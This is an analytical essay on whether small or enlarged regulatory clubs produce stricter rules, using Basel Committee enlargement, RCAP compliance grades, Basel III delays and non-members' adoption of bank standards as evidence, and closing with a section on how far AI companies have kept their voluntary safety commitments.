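Jeric's *Managing risks, preventing crises* describes how the financial crisis provoked a public backlash and undermined regulators' faith in efficient, rational markets. These would probably have led to stricter rules even if the Committee had kept its 13 members, so the improvement from Basel II to Basel III is not evidence that enlargement makes rules stricter.

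The Basel Committee weakened its proposals even in periods when its membership hardly changed. The small Committee weakened Basel II between its first draft in 1999 and the final text in 2004. Only Spain joined in that time, in 2001, after the existing members had already accepted the modelled approach. The 27 members of the enlarged Committee published ambitious proposals in December 2009 and weakened them over the following year, when nobody joined. New members can therefore hardly explain why the proposals became weaker between draft and final text.

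Lall attributes the second case to the return of economic growth and fading public anger. At about the same time, the work moved from the G20, where elected leaders negotiated under public scrutiny, to the Committee's closed working groups. The G20 had demanded stricter rules even though it included all the large emerging economies, so broad membership did not prevent ambition there. But Lall cannot easily separate the effect of moving the work to closed groups from that of declining public interest.

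The enlargement disproves the strongest version of the case for small clubs, that doubling the membership must weaken the rules. A committee of 13 might have written an even stricter Basel III, but probably not a much stricter one, because the members known to have resisted strict proposals would have been on it too. The newcomers' participation was also limited, so this was a mild test of enlargement. If all 27 members had bargained as hard as Germany did over the output floor, they might have agreed on much less.

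The 2017 reforms are a further test, because public anger about the crisis had largely passed by then. The larger Committee still agreed by consensus to limit banks' use of their own models and to tighten the leverage ratio for the most important global banks. Its members took seven years after the main Basel III text to finish the reforms, but the best-documented resistance came from Europe, where most of the original members are.

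## Whether governments followed the bank rules they agreed

The countries that joined the Basel Committee in 2009 wrote its capital rules into national law more faithfully than most of the older members did. Assessors graded 12 of the 14 newcomers "compliant", compared with three of the 13 older members. But they graded only the text of the rules, not whether banks followed them. Old and new members have fallen behind about equally often on the final part of Basel III.

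### How members check one another

The Basel Committee began formal inspections under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) in 2012, three years after its membership grew. One part of the programme uses members' own reports to track whether they adopt each standard on time. In the other, officials from other members' central banks and regulators compare a country's rules with the Basel text.

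The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes the procedure, which takes about a year. The country first assesses itself. The inspectors then go through the standard line by line, with two people covering each part. They count a national rule only if it is public, if banks treat it as binding and if a court would probably uphold it. To work out how much each departure from the standard matters, they also ask for data from a sample of banks that together normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets.

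Suppose a country lets banks ignore the risk on certain derivatives. A bank with $9 million of capital reports risk-weighted assets of $100 million, so its capital ratio is 9%. Without the exemption, its risk-weighted assets would be $110 million and its ratio about 8.2%. The assessors would treat the exemption as material if many large banks gained that much, but would probably overlook it if it changed the ratio by a hundredth of a percentage point.

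The Basel Committee uses four grades. A country is "compliant" if it has met all the minimum provisions without material differences, and "largely compliant" if it has missed only minor provisions. It is "materially non-compliant" if it has missed key provisions or if its departures could materially affect financial stability or fair competition. The Committee renamed this third grade "partially non-compliant" in October 2025, according to a note on its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022). The lowest grade is "non-compliant".

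A poor grade has few formal consequences, and no one can fine the country for it. The Committee publishes the report, the country says in later years what it has changed, and future assessors normally return to the unresolved points. The assessors and a separate review team must be independent of the assessed country, but the full Committee, which includes that country, approves the report and decides on the grade. NCAER's *Basel Committee at 50* argues that public reporting of gaps makes members' commitments more credible, and notes that several other financial standard-setters have copied the system.

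The Financial Stability Board (FSB) uses two kinds of peer review. A country review examines one member, and a thematic review compares all members on one subject. Members must take part, but they don't receive an overall grade, and much of the FSB's other monitoring depends on what they report about themselves. For banks, the FSB regularly monitors only five of the 12 parts of its standard for winding up failing financial institutions.

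### The grades

The Committee assessed all its members' capital rules between 2012 and 2016. It treated the nine members that then belonged to the European Union as one, because they shared the same rules.

| | Compliant | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members before 2009 | Canada (2014), Japan (2012), Switzerland (2013) | United States (2014) | European Union (2014): Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |
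| Admitted in 2009 | Argentina (2016), Australia (2014), Brazil (2013), China (2013), Hong Kong (2015), India (2015), Mexico (2015), Russia (2016), Saudi Arabia (2015), Singapore (2013), South Africa (2015), Türkiye (2016) | Indonesia (2016), Korea (2016) | None |

Counting the EU as one jurisdiction narrows the gap, but the newcomers still did better. Of their 14 sets of rules, 12 were compliant, compared with three of five for the other members. This is hard to reconcile with the ownership argument that countries follow rules they helped to write, since British, German and American regulators had far more influence over Basel III than Argentina's did.

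The EU received the worst overall grade of any member. Assessors examined 14 components and found the rules on banks' own credit-risk models materially non-compliant, as beSpacific reported, partly because they treated government debt and loans to small businesses leniently. The rules on derivatives received the lowest grade. A derivative can lose value because the other party has become less likely to pay, and Basel III requires banks to hold capital against this "credit valuation adjustment" (CVA) risk. The EU had exempted many contracts with companies, pension funds and governments from this requirement.

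In the United States, the assessors found seven of 13 components compliant, four largely compliant and two materially non-compliant, according to American Banker. The last two were the rules on securitisation (securities made from packaged loans) and the standardised approach to market risk. Congress caused part of the problem when, after the financial crisis, it ordered regulators to stop relying on credit ratings, even though the securitisation rules they had agreed in Basel used them.

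Later grades show a smaller gap. The Committee's large-exposures standard limits how much a bank may lend to one borrower or connected group. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) reports that by October 2025 assessors had found the rules of 13 members compliant and those of five, including the EU, largely compliant. The United States was in the second group, and the United Kingdom joined it that December, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). At least ten of the 13 older member countries therefore missed the top grade again, though not by much.

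### What the grades leave out

Countries can improve their grades by amending their rules during an assessment. The assessors take account of any amendment the country finalises before a cut-off date, usually nearly three months before publication. The Committee can postpone that date, normally by no more than three months, if the amendment would materially improve the rules. Brazil and China both amended rules during their assessments.

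That is a success for the programme, because its purpose is to improve the rules, but it makes the table harder to interpret. A bank regulator that can issue a circular on its own authority may be able to correct a mistake in weeks, while the European Commission has to take most changes to the EU's capital rules through the European Parliament and the member governments. The grades therefore partly measure how quickly a government can react to criticism, and some of the difference between Brazil's and the EU's grades may come from their lawmaking procedures.

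Countries with simpler banking systems also had fewer ways to fall short of the rules. Basel let national regulators decide whether banks could use their own models, and some newcomers had not allowed it, so they had no model rules for assessors to mark down. The EU had thousands of banks, many of which used models.

The grades also don't measure how strict a country's rules are overall, because assessors don't let a stricter rule in one area make up for a weaker one elsewhere. ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by the main American bank lobby, expected the United States to set the output floor on banks' models at 100% instead of the 72.5% in the Basel text, but warned that it could still get a poor grade because of technical differences. The lobby has an interest in discrediting the assessments, but it is right that a country could demand more capital than Basel requires and still score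 badly.

The most serious limit is that assessors aren't expected to verify what banks do. *Governing Finance* (2008), by the political scientist Andrew Walter, shows why this matters. It studies Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the 1997 Asian financial crisis, when the International Monetary Fund and foreign investors were pressing their governments to adopt international standards. Walter expected mock compliance, his term for rules kept only on paper, where real compliance would be costly for influential domestic firms and outsiders would struggle to detect the difference. Governments had much more room to pretend in bank supervision than in publishing economic statistics, where anyone could see whether the figures had appeared.

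Suppose a bank has $100 million of fully weighted loans and $8 million of capital, in a country whose rules copy Basel's word for word. Borrowers stop paying on $5 million of the loans, and the bank will not recover the money. If the supervisor makes the bank write those loans off, its capital falls to $3 million and its ratio to about 3.2%. If the supervisor lets the bank keep treating them as good loans, it still reports 8%. An RCAP team reading the country's rules would find nothing wrong in either case. The International Monetary Fund and World Bank assess supervision in practice separately, but their assessments don't affect the RCAP grades.

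### Silicon Valley Bank

Governments can also weaken a standard openly by exempting some of their banks. Basel standards are meant for internationally active banks, and each country has some freedom to decide which of its banks qualify.

In 2018 Congress raised the size at which American banks face the strictest rules, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve wrote the detailed exemptions. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022, below the new main threshold of $250 billion. It did not have to meet the Basel requirement to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress. It could leave unrealised losses on some of its bonds out of its capital ratio, although Basel III requires banks to deduct them.

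Interest rates rose in 2022 and the bank's bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023, after the bank announced losses and a plan to raise capital, depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. Regulators closed it the next day.

The Federal Reserve calculated in an April 2023 review that, under the pre-2019 rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. That shortfall would have given supervisors a clear reason to intervene earlier. But Greg Feldberg of Yale's Program on Financial Stability estimated from the bank's public accounts that it would have passed the liquidity test. The test also assumes that deposits leave much more slowly than they did. And most of the bank's bond losses, about $15 billion, were on bonds it intended to hold until they matured, and Basel III doesn't deduct such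 losses from capital either. The exemptions removed safeguards, but applying Basel III in full might not have saved the bank.

In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Basel Committee rated the United States largely compliant with its standards on large exposures and stable funding, Risk & Compliance reported. The stable-funding standard limits how far banks can rely on money that may leave quickly. Silicon Valley Bank had been exempt from the American version of that rule. Such exemptions had little effect on American grades because the assessors judged the rules for internationally active banks, as their instructions require.

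### The Quarles review

Quarles had also chaired the FSB, from December 2018 to December 2021, and in 2025 he led a review of how well its members had carried out the reforms agreed since the financial crisis. The G20 had requested the review because it was concerned that governments were losing their commitment to the reforms. Quarles worked with four senior officials, from Saudi Arabia, Germany, Japan and the Bank for International Settlements. They relied on existing monitoring reports and made no new inspections, so the review has the weaknesses of self-reporting. Their interim report of October 2025 concluded that members had not completely achieved "full, timely and consistent implementation".

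| Reform | What the review found in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| First Basel III standards, 2010 | Members had adopted a significant number of them, in many cases well after the deadline |
| Final Basel III standards, 2017 | Incomplete, with gaps in some of the largest markets |
| Extra loss-absorbing funds for the most important global banks | Every home or key host country of these banks required them, except Brazil |
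| Winding up failing institutions | Important gaps in legal powers and emergency funding |
| Pay at financial firms | Banks were ahead of insurers and asset managers |
| Money market funds | Nine countries with about 95% of the assets were generally in line with the 2012 recommendations |
| Securitisation | All but six members had adopted rules on sellers' incentives, and all but two the revised capital rules |
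| Data on securities lending and similar loans | One member complied fully, 14 partly and nine not at all |
| Derivatives traded outside exchanges | Largely complete, with gaps mainly in small markets |

Members had generally made the most progress on the recommendations they agreed soon after the crisis. Quarles and his colleagues suggest that recent memory of the crisis encouraged members to act, and that the COVID-19 pandemic later distracted regulators. The early reforms have also had longer to take effect.

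Members have a poor record on securities lending, which is surprising because they mainly had to collect and share data. In these transactions an investor lends securities or borrows cash against them, often for a very short time. If the transactions suddenly stop, losses can spread across markets. Governments blamed the delay in the data on old computer systems and confidentiality laws. Some also put off a related rule that sets minimum collateral for these loans, because other countries had postponed it. Others thought some of the recommendations would cost more than they were worth in a small market. These gaps matter more than they once did, because institutions other than banks held 49.1% of the world's financial assets by 2023.

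FSB members did better on too-big-to-fail banks where each bank had to meet a numerical requirement. All the global banks subject to the final minimum for loss-absorbing funds were estimated to have met it in 2022. Governments were slower to give authorities the power and money to close such a bank in an orderly way. The failure of Credit Suisse in 2023 led Switzerland to begin large reforms of its system, although its capital rules had earned the top RCAP grade ten years before. The review called it "far from ideal" that a country should need a major crisis to act.

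Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, sent the interim report to G20 finance ministers and warned that the gaps left the financial system vulnerable to shocks (FSB, 2025). The review's second phase was to recommend better ways to monitor members. The FSB published the resulting report in October 2026, according to the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による「G20金融規制改革の実施モニタリングレビュー：2026年報告書」の公表について* (2026).

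### Delays to the final Basel III standards

Members of the Basel Committee originally had until January 2022 to apply the 2017 standards, and the Committee extended the deadline by a year because of the pandemic. By 30 September 2026, nearly four years after the revised deadline, only 47% of members had put all the standards into effect (Basel Committee, 2026). The new credit-risk rules and the output floor were in force in about 85% of members, the rules on credit valuation adjustment (CVA) risk in nearly 70%, and the market-risk rules, which cover losses from trading, in just over 40%. The Committee expected most of the remaining gaps to close in the first half of 2027.

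American regulators proposed their version of Basel III in July 2023. It would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 19%. The banks campaigned against it, and in September 2024 Michael Barr, who had succeeded Quarles as vice chair for supervision, offered to cut the increase to 9%. The regulators adopted neither version. In May 2025, the governors and supervisors who oversee the Committee unanimously repeated that they expected members to apply Basel III in full and as soon as possible. Quarles and his colleagues reported that October that the new American administration was highly likely to change the proposal and had not announced a new timetable. The Committee doesn't plan to publish a grade for the American rules on risk-weighted assets until 2029.

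The EU has applied most of the package since 1 January 2025. It postponed the market-risk rules to January 2026 and then, as JD Supra reports, to January 2027. The European Commission said it wanted to keep competition fair for European banks while other major countries, especially the United States, had not applied the rules.

Britain will start applying the rules on 1 January 2027. In January 2025 its regulator postponed the start from an earlier date, citing uncertainty about American plans. In July 2025 it proposed waiting until 2028 to apply the market-risk rules on banks' own models.

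Several newcomers are also behind. In October 2025 Argentina and Australia had taken no steps on market risk or CVA risk, and Brazil had delayed its market-risk rules and not started on CVA risk. India had taken no steps on the standardised credit-risk rules or CVA risk, Mexico had no draft for the output floor, and Türkiye had only drafts for most of the standards. Altogether, Quarles and his colleagues found that about half of each group was behind, with six of the 13 newcomers whose progress the Committee still follows (Russia has sent no update since 2021) and three of the six older members, again counting the EU as one. The newcomers' lead in the earlier grades may therefore reflect when they were assessed, soon after joining and while officials from other countries were reading their rules.

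### Size or power

Club size cannot explain why some members complied better than others, because all of them belonged to the same committee of 27 when assessors graded their capital rules. It might still have affected how well the group complied as a whole. The Committee never graded its members when it was smaller, but they adopted Basel II unevenly. The United States helped to write that framework and then required it only for its largest internationally active banks. None of those banks used it for their official capital ratios until 2014, ten years after the Committee published it, whereas European banks had started using it in 2007 and 2008.

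Supporters of small clubs also expect members to monitor one another more closely when there are few of them. In Basel, members began monitoring one another more closely after the enlargement. The most likely reason is the financial crisis, which had shown how weak rules in one country could harm others, but 27 members were evidently not too many to inspect.

A member's power explains more, but not everything. The EU and the United States, the two members best able to ignore criticism, received two of the four grades below "compliant", including the lowest. Yet Japan and China are also financial powers, and both were graded compliant. Chinese banks were expanding abroad at the time and had reason to want foreign regulators to trust them. In the EU and the United States, legislatures also wrote parts of the rules, and banks and other businesses could seek exceptions there that their regulators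 had not obtained in Basel. With so few large members, it is hard to separate the effect of power from that of lawmaking.

The effect of a member's power is clearer in what happened after it fell short. Brazil and China changed their rules before the assessors had finished, whereas the EU still has its exemption for derivatives more than a decade after receiving the lowest grade for it. When the United States delayed the final standards, Britain and the EU delayed parts of their own so that their banks would not be at a disadvantage, but no large member cited Argentina's delays as a reason to wait.

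## Whether countries outside the room accepted the bank rules

Most countries without a seat on the Basel Committee have based their bank rules on its standards. They did so mainly to impress investors and foreign regulators, and many of their officials doubted that the newer standards suited local banks. There is little evidence that the Committee's enlargement in 2009 made outsiders more willing to adopt its standards.

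A government can adopt a rule without believing that it had a fair say in the drafting (input legitimacy) or that the rule works (output legitimacy). Adoption is easy to count because bank rules are public, but researchers have to infer acceptance from the reasons officials give, which parts of a standard they leave out, and whether they enforce the rest.

### How far the standards spread

The 1988 accord spread around the world while the Committee was still a small club. Quillin counts more than 100 countries that had implemented it by the late 1990s, although it was unenforceable and nobody had campaigned systematically for its adoption.

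Before the enlargement, many outsiders also planned to adopt Basel II. The Financial Stability Institute (2006), part of the Bank for International Settlements, surveyed countries and territories outside the Committee and received 98 replies. It concluded that 95 countries planned to adopt the new framework, though this total may include some of the Committee's own members. GlobalCapital's *Basel II Implementation ‘Widespread’, FSI Survey Finds* reports that 106 countries had adopted Basel II or planned to in 2008, and 112 in the next survey. Nearly all of these countries had therefore made their plans while the Committee had 13 member countries.

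Non-members carried out only some of these plans. Jones and Zeitz (2017), in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, used the Institute's data for 100 non-members in 2015, dividing Basel II into ten parts and Basel III into eight. They found that 71 countries applied at least one part of Basel II and 41 at least one part of Basel III, but that on average countries had adopted only 3.5 of Basel II's ten parts and 1.3 of Basel III's eight.

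A survey in May 2018 found more countries using Basel III. *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (Hohl, Sison and colleagues, 2018) classified non-members by the version of the capital rules they used.

| Region | Basel I | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Americas | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| Asia | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Europe | 1 | 1 | 31 |
| Middle East | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 60 |

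More than half of the Basel III countries are in Europe, and 23 of them follow European Union (EU) legislation, so those 23 did not each decide separately to adopt the standard. The Financial Stability Institute's earlier annual surveys left out EU members, according to its *FSI Survey* (2014). This omission accounts for some of the apparent growth since 2015. Outside Europe, as many countries were still using Basel I as had moved to Basel III.

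A country could also count as a Basel III country without adopting all of Basel III. It had to adopt the new definition of capital, the new minimum ratios and at least two of the methods for measuring risk. Only 16 of the 100 countries had adopted the leverage ratio, and 54 had adopted the requirement to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress.

### What outsiders changed

In the 2018 survey, 97 of 100 countries had modified the capital rules in some way. Many exempted banks that do little trading from the rules on trading losses. Others made the rules stricter, and 18 of the 60 Basel III countries set higher minimum capital ratios than the Committee required.

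Countries that adopt only some of the rules can also leave out a safeguard. Forty of the Basel III countries let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. Six of the 40 also had the leverage ratio, which limits the damage if a model is wrong. Another 24, all in Europe, had an older floor on modelled requirements. The other ten had neither protection.

The standards were not very strict for many outsiders. Jones and Zeitz cite a 2011 World Bank survey in which only 15% of regulators outside the Committee said Basel II had significantly affected how much capital their banks held. More than a third of African regulators already required more capital than either Basel II or Basel III. The wide adoption of these standards is therefore weak evidence that outsiders would accept a rule expensive for their companies.

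### Banks with business abroad

Countries outside the room differed greatly in how much of Basel II they adopted. In 2008, Colombia had six of its ten parts and Madagascar had one, according to *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019).

In their earlier paper, Jones and Zeitz looked at what the keener adopters had in common. Among countries with financial sectors of similar size relative to the economy, those with at least one domestic bank operating abroad had adopted 1.15 more parts of Basel II by 2008 than those without one. The average for all non-members was then 2.11 parts. In 2015, countries with a domestic bank abroad had adopted 0.76 more parts of Basel III.

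Foreign regulators give such countries a practical reason to adopt the standards. Suppose a Kenyan bank wants to open in London. Under the Basel framework, British regulators are supposed to check whether Kenya supervises the bank adequately, using compliance with Basel standards as the test. If they are satisfied, the bank can open a branch and move money freely between London and Nairobi. If not, they can make it set up a separate British company under their direct supervision, which costs more. This works much like a market-access condition, although the penalty falls only on banks that want to expand abroad.

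Foreign ownership of local banks made no significant difference to how much of Basel II a country adopted, but countries with bigger financial sectors adopted more. An increase in bank lending to the private sector equal to about 39% of national income was associated with adopting roughly two more parts. Jones and Zeitz think this is because the standards suit countries with developed financial systems better, which would mean that some governments adopted them on their merits.

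These are correlations from a small sample with many gaps in the data, and Jones and Zeitz could not test all the explanations together. Countries with banks abroad may also have had more capable regulators, who would have adopted more of the rules anyway.

### Eleven cases

Interviews with the people involved give more direct evidence of motives. For *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, Jones (2020) and 13 co-authors interviewed more than 200 regulators, bankers and other specialists. They studied ten poorer countries and the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose eight members share one set of bank rules.

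| Country or union | Parts of Basel II and III adopted by January 2019, out of 18 | Main supporters of adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 14 | Politicians, later joined by regulators and banks | Ambitious adoption |
| Rwanda | 10 | Politicians | Ambitious adoption |
| West African union | 10 | Central bank, under IMF influence | Ambitious adoption |
| Ghana | 8 | Politicians | Ambitious adoption |
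| Tanzania | 8 | Regulators | Selective adoption |
| Kenya | 7 | Regulators | Selective adoption |
| Nigeria | 6 | Regulators | Mock compliance |
| Bolivia | 5 | Regulators | Selective adoption |
| Angola | 5 | Politicians | Mock compliance |
| Vietnam | 3 | Reformist politicians | Mock compliance |
| Ethiopia | 0 | None | Stayed with Basel I |

Jones found that concern about financial risk was rarely the main reason countries adopted the Basel rules. Rwanda's government wanted to turn Kigali into a financial centre, and in 2015 it committed to adopting Basel II and III quickly, though the country's entire financial sector had only about $1 billion of liquid assets. In Ghana, adoption advanced under the New Patriotic Party because the party wanted to make the country a financial centre for West Africa. Adoption stalled under the rival party, which preferred to direct credit to productive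 industries.

Regulators were more cautious than politicians, but many cared about their standing with colleagues abroad. Many senior officials had worked at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Bank, and many took pride in applying the latest standards. Bolivian regulators wrote a wide range of Basel rules into a draft law on financial services. Politicians then added measures to steer lending towards their own economic goals, and Bolivia adopted much less than the regulators had wanted.

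This professional respect is a kind of acceptance, but it doesn't quite amount to output legitimacy, because an official may admire a standard because respected colleagues use it, without having seen it work in a country like their own. In most of the cases, regulators doubted that the more complex parts of Basel II and III suited local banks. Nigeria's regulators believed more strongly in the rules themselves, because they were looking for a better way to supervise large banks that had expanded abroad.

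Governments seldom adopted the rules because of direct outside pressure. Jones found that it was an important cause only in the West African union, where the IMF pushed for adoption, and in Angola, where foreign banks might have stopped handling payments for local ones. Walter similarly describes "sharp limits" on the ability of the IMF and World Bank to enforce the standards, which they promoted through their reviews of countries' financial systems. In 2011 the two institutions and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) advised countries with few supervisors to get basic supervision right first and adopt the advanced capital rules at their own pace. Many poorer countries moved faster than that advice seemed to warrant.

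Banks were not the main force behind adoption in any of the 11 cases. Most of these countries had few banks with business abroad, so this does not necessarily contradict the finding about such banks. Pakistan's banks became strong supporters of Basel III only after expanding into other countries.

### Rules on paper

Authorities in Angola, Nigeria and Vietnam adopted Basel rules but did not properly enforce them. Angolan politicians used banks to lend to their allies, which strict supervision would have made harder. But they needed foreign banks to move oil profits out of the country, and adopting the rules helped to reassure those banks. The chapter on Angola takes its title, "For the English to see", from a Portuguese expression for things people do only for show.

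Nigeria's regulators, by contrast, wanted the standards but feared that enforcing them would expose several fragile banks and shake confidence in the rest. Weak enforcement therefore does not always mean that a government rejects a rule.

Ethiopia openly rejected Basel II and III. Its government wanted to direct credit to chosen industries, whereas the Basel framework assumes that markets will decide where most loans go. Ethiopia had no foreign banks, and its own banks could not operate abroad, so it lost little by staying with Basel I. Countries that adopted rules they doubted usually had more to lose by refusing.

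### The cost to supervisors

Basel I was 30 pages long, while the full set of Basel III standards runs to more than 1,800. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England said a clerk could work out a bank's capital requirement under Basel I on the back of an envelope. Under Basel II, the same task for a large bank could take more than 200 million calculations.

Supervisors need enough skilled staff to check those calculations. In an FSB survey, supervisors from emerging and developing countries named a shortage of such staff as the biggest obstacle to applying Basel II and III. Complex rules also take time away from other work, such as checking whether banks have admitted their bad loans.

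Some of this effort brings little benefit. Basel II's standard method relies on credit ratings, and in many poorer countries few companies have them. If a Ghanaian manufacturer has no rating, a bank must give its loan a risk weight very similar to the one in Basel I. The regulator has then introduced a more complicated system but learned little more about the loan.

The Committee's members often spare their smaller banks these burdens. Brazil applies the full Basel III framework only to its six largest internationally active banks, and the United States exempts banks with less than $500 million of assets. Many poorer countries apply Basel II and III across their commercial banks, even though those banks are much smaller than the ones the Committee had in mind. Jones thinks regulators in these countries have been less bold than the members in adapting the standards.

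One reason may be that outsiders have to do more to earn trust. Hohl and colleagues note that regulators outside the Committee are free to simplify the rules, but need other countries to see their supervision as rigorous enough. An American regulator can exempt a small bank without putting the reputation of the whole American banking system at risk, but a regulator in a country that investors know little about may not have the same trust.

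### Consultation without a vote

Outsiders had three main ways to comment on the rules. Anyone could reply to the Committee's public consultations, although developing countries' objections to Basel II in 2001 came too late. The Basel Consultative Group brought together officials from member and non-member countries. After the financial crisis, the FSB set up six regional groups, where its members discuss financial stability and planned reforms with other countries.

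The regional groups publish only brief summaries of their meetings. Regulators told Jones's team that the meetings gave them no meaningful influence over how standards were designed, and that participants mostly discussed problems in applying rules that others had written. Jones describes the Basel Consultative Group as dominated by developed countries. Developing countries' regulators complained that specific parts of Basel III were too complex, but the Committee did not change them.

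Outsiders did get two modest concessions. The small Committee included a simplified method in Basel II for countries with few supervisors. This method closely resembled Basel I, and only ten of the 100 countries in the 2018 survey used it. In November 2019, the enlarged Committee and the Consultative Group issued a joint statement on adapting the rules. According to the Basel Committee, they said that non-members could apply standards "broadly consistent with the principles" of the originals, and that no bank had to use its own models.

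The statement answered regulators' requests for international guidance on how far they could simplify the rules. It gave them some protection against criticism that simpler rules were weak. But they still had to design those rules themselves, although they were often the people with the least time to do so.

The FSB also considered letting outside countries share seats, as at the IMF and World Bank, where one board member can represent several countries. It rejected this model in 2014, arguing partly that it would make discussions "more rigid". Instead, it gave additional seats to emerging economies that were already members, which increased the influence of some newcomers but gave none to the countries still outside.

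### Whether the enlargement raised acceptance

The chairmen who admitted new members to the Basel Committee in 2009 hoped this would help the rules spread. The adoption figures offer little support for this. More than 100 countries adopted the 1988 accord in about a decade, when the Committee was small. Eight years after the larger Committee published Basel III, 40 of the 100 non-members in the survey had not moved to it.

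This comparison is unfair to the larger Committee in some ways. Basel III is far more complicated than the 1988 accord, and the financial crisis had damaged the reputation of the regulators who wrote the earlier rules. Outsiders might have adopted even less of Basel III if the Committee had kept its old membership.

The enlargement also changed little for the poorest countries. Of the world's 84 low- and lower-middle-income countries, only India and Indonesia had seats on the Committee, and officials from a country such as Rwanda had no obvious reason to feel that either country represented them.

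Jones and Zeitz noticed that many of the African countries that had adopted parts of Basel II were close to South Africa, the Committee's only African member. Having a neighbour on the Committee might therefore encourage adoption. They suspect that links between banking systems explain the pattern. A regulator who supervises a bank together with South African colleagues has a reason to use the same rules as they do, whether or not South Africa helped to write them.

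The motives in the case studies are stronger evidence against the chairmen's idea. Jones identifies four main incentives to adopt the standards: attracting foreign capital, helping domestic banks expand abroad, keeping up with other regulators, and regular contact with the IMF and World Bank. None of these depends on who sits on the Committee. But the interviews were with officials, bankers and other specialists, so they provide little evidence of what the public in these countries thought of the rules or the people who wrote them.

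Market pressure and professional reputation therefore explain adoption better than wider membership does. Few governments were forced to adopt the standards, but many had no other easy way to persuade outsiders that their banks were safe. In January 2016, three days after other countries lifted economic sanctions on Iran, its central bank governor said the country would move quickly to adopt the latest Basel standards. Iran had no part in writing them, but it wanted foreign companies to trust its banks.

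Outsiders have nevertheless shown less resentment over bank rules than over international tax, where developing countries moved negotiations to the UN. This may be partly because they can adapt the Basel standards. A regulator who dislikes the rules on banks' own risk models can leave them out and keep the rest, but a country that loses revenue under an international tax agreement cannot change how the revenue is divided by itself.

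## What agreements among AI companies have delivered

AI companies have kept their promises to test models and publish documents better than their promises to withhold models. Since 2023 the leading developers have made several joint commitments, none of which carries a penalty for breaking it. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, and they understand the technology better than any government does, yet they have not produced strict rules. This suggests that having few participants is not enough to produce such rules.

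### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have employees and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could copy and run them.

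Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offered rewards to outsiders who reported flaws. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers scored every company independently, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

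The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92.2%. Many earned those points only because they made no models that generate sound or images, but the eight that did averaged 83.9%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information with the government, which they did through their testing agreements.

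A company could score low and still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. It might, for example, protect its weights well but keep the details secret from thieves. A high score may also reflect something the company would have done without the promise. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have told their customers that anyway. The White House had set up no way of checking whether companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done because of a commitment, perhaps six months after making it.

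### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In the next round, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Each company was to define the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

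| When the company published its framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Mid-2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Early 2025, around the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (draft only) |

The three leading developers had already published frameworks, so this part of the commitment required little of them. It probably influenced others, because so many frameworks appeared around the deadline. Several signatories missed the deadline, including Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Elon Musk's xAI promised to finish its draft within three months but took about six.

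The Seoul text also came closer than the White House commitments to limiting what companies could build. But each company chose its own limit and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it.

### Grades in 2026

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and it organised a 2023 open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. A panel of outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. The four with the best overall results received these grades:

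| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

All four did worst or nearly worst on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. The other five companies failed in that area. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did best on sharing information, which costs a developer much less than delaying a product.

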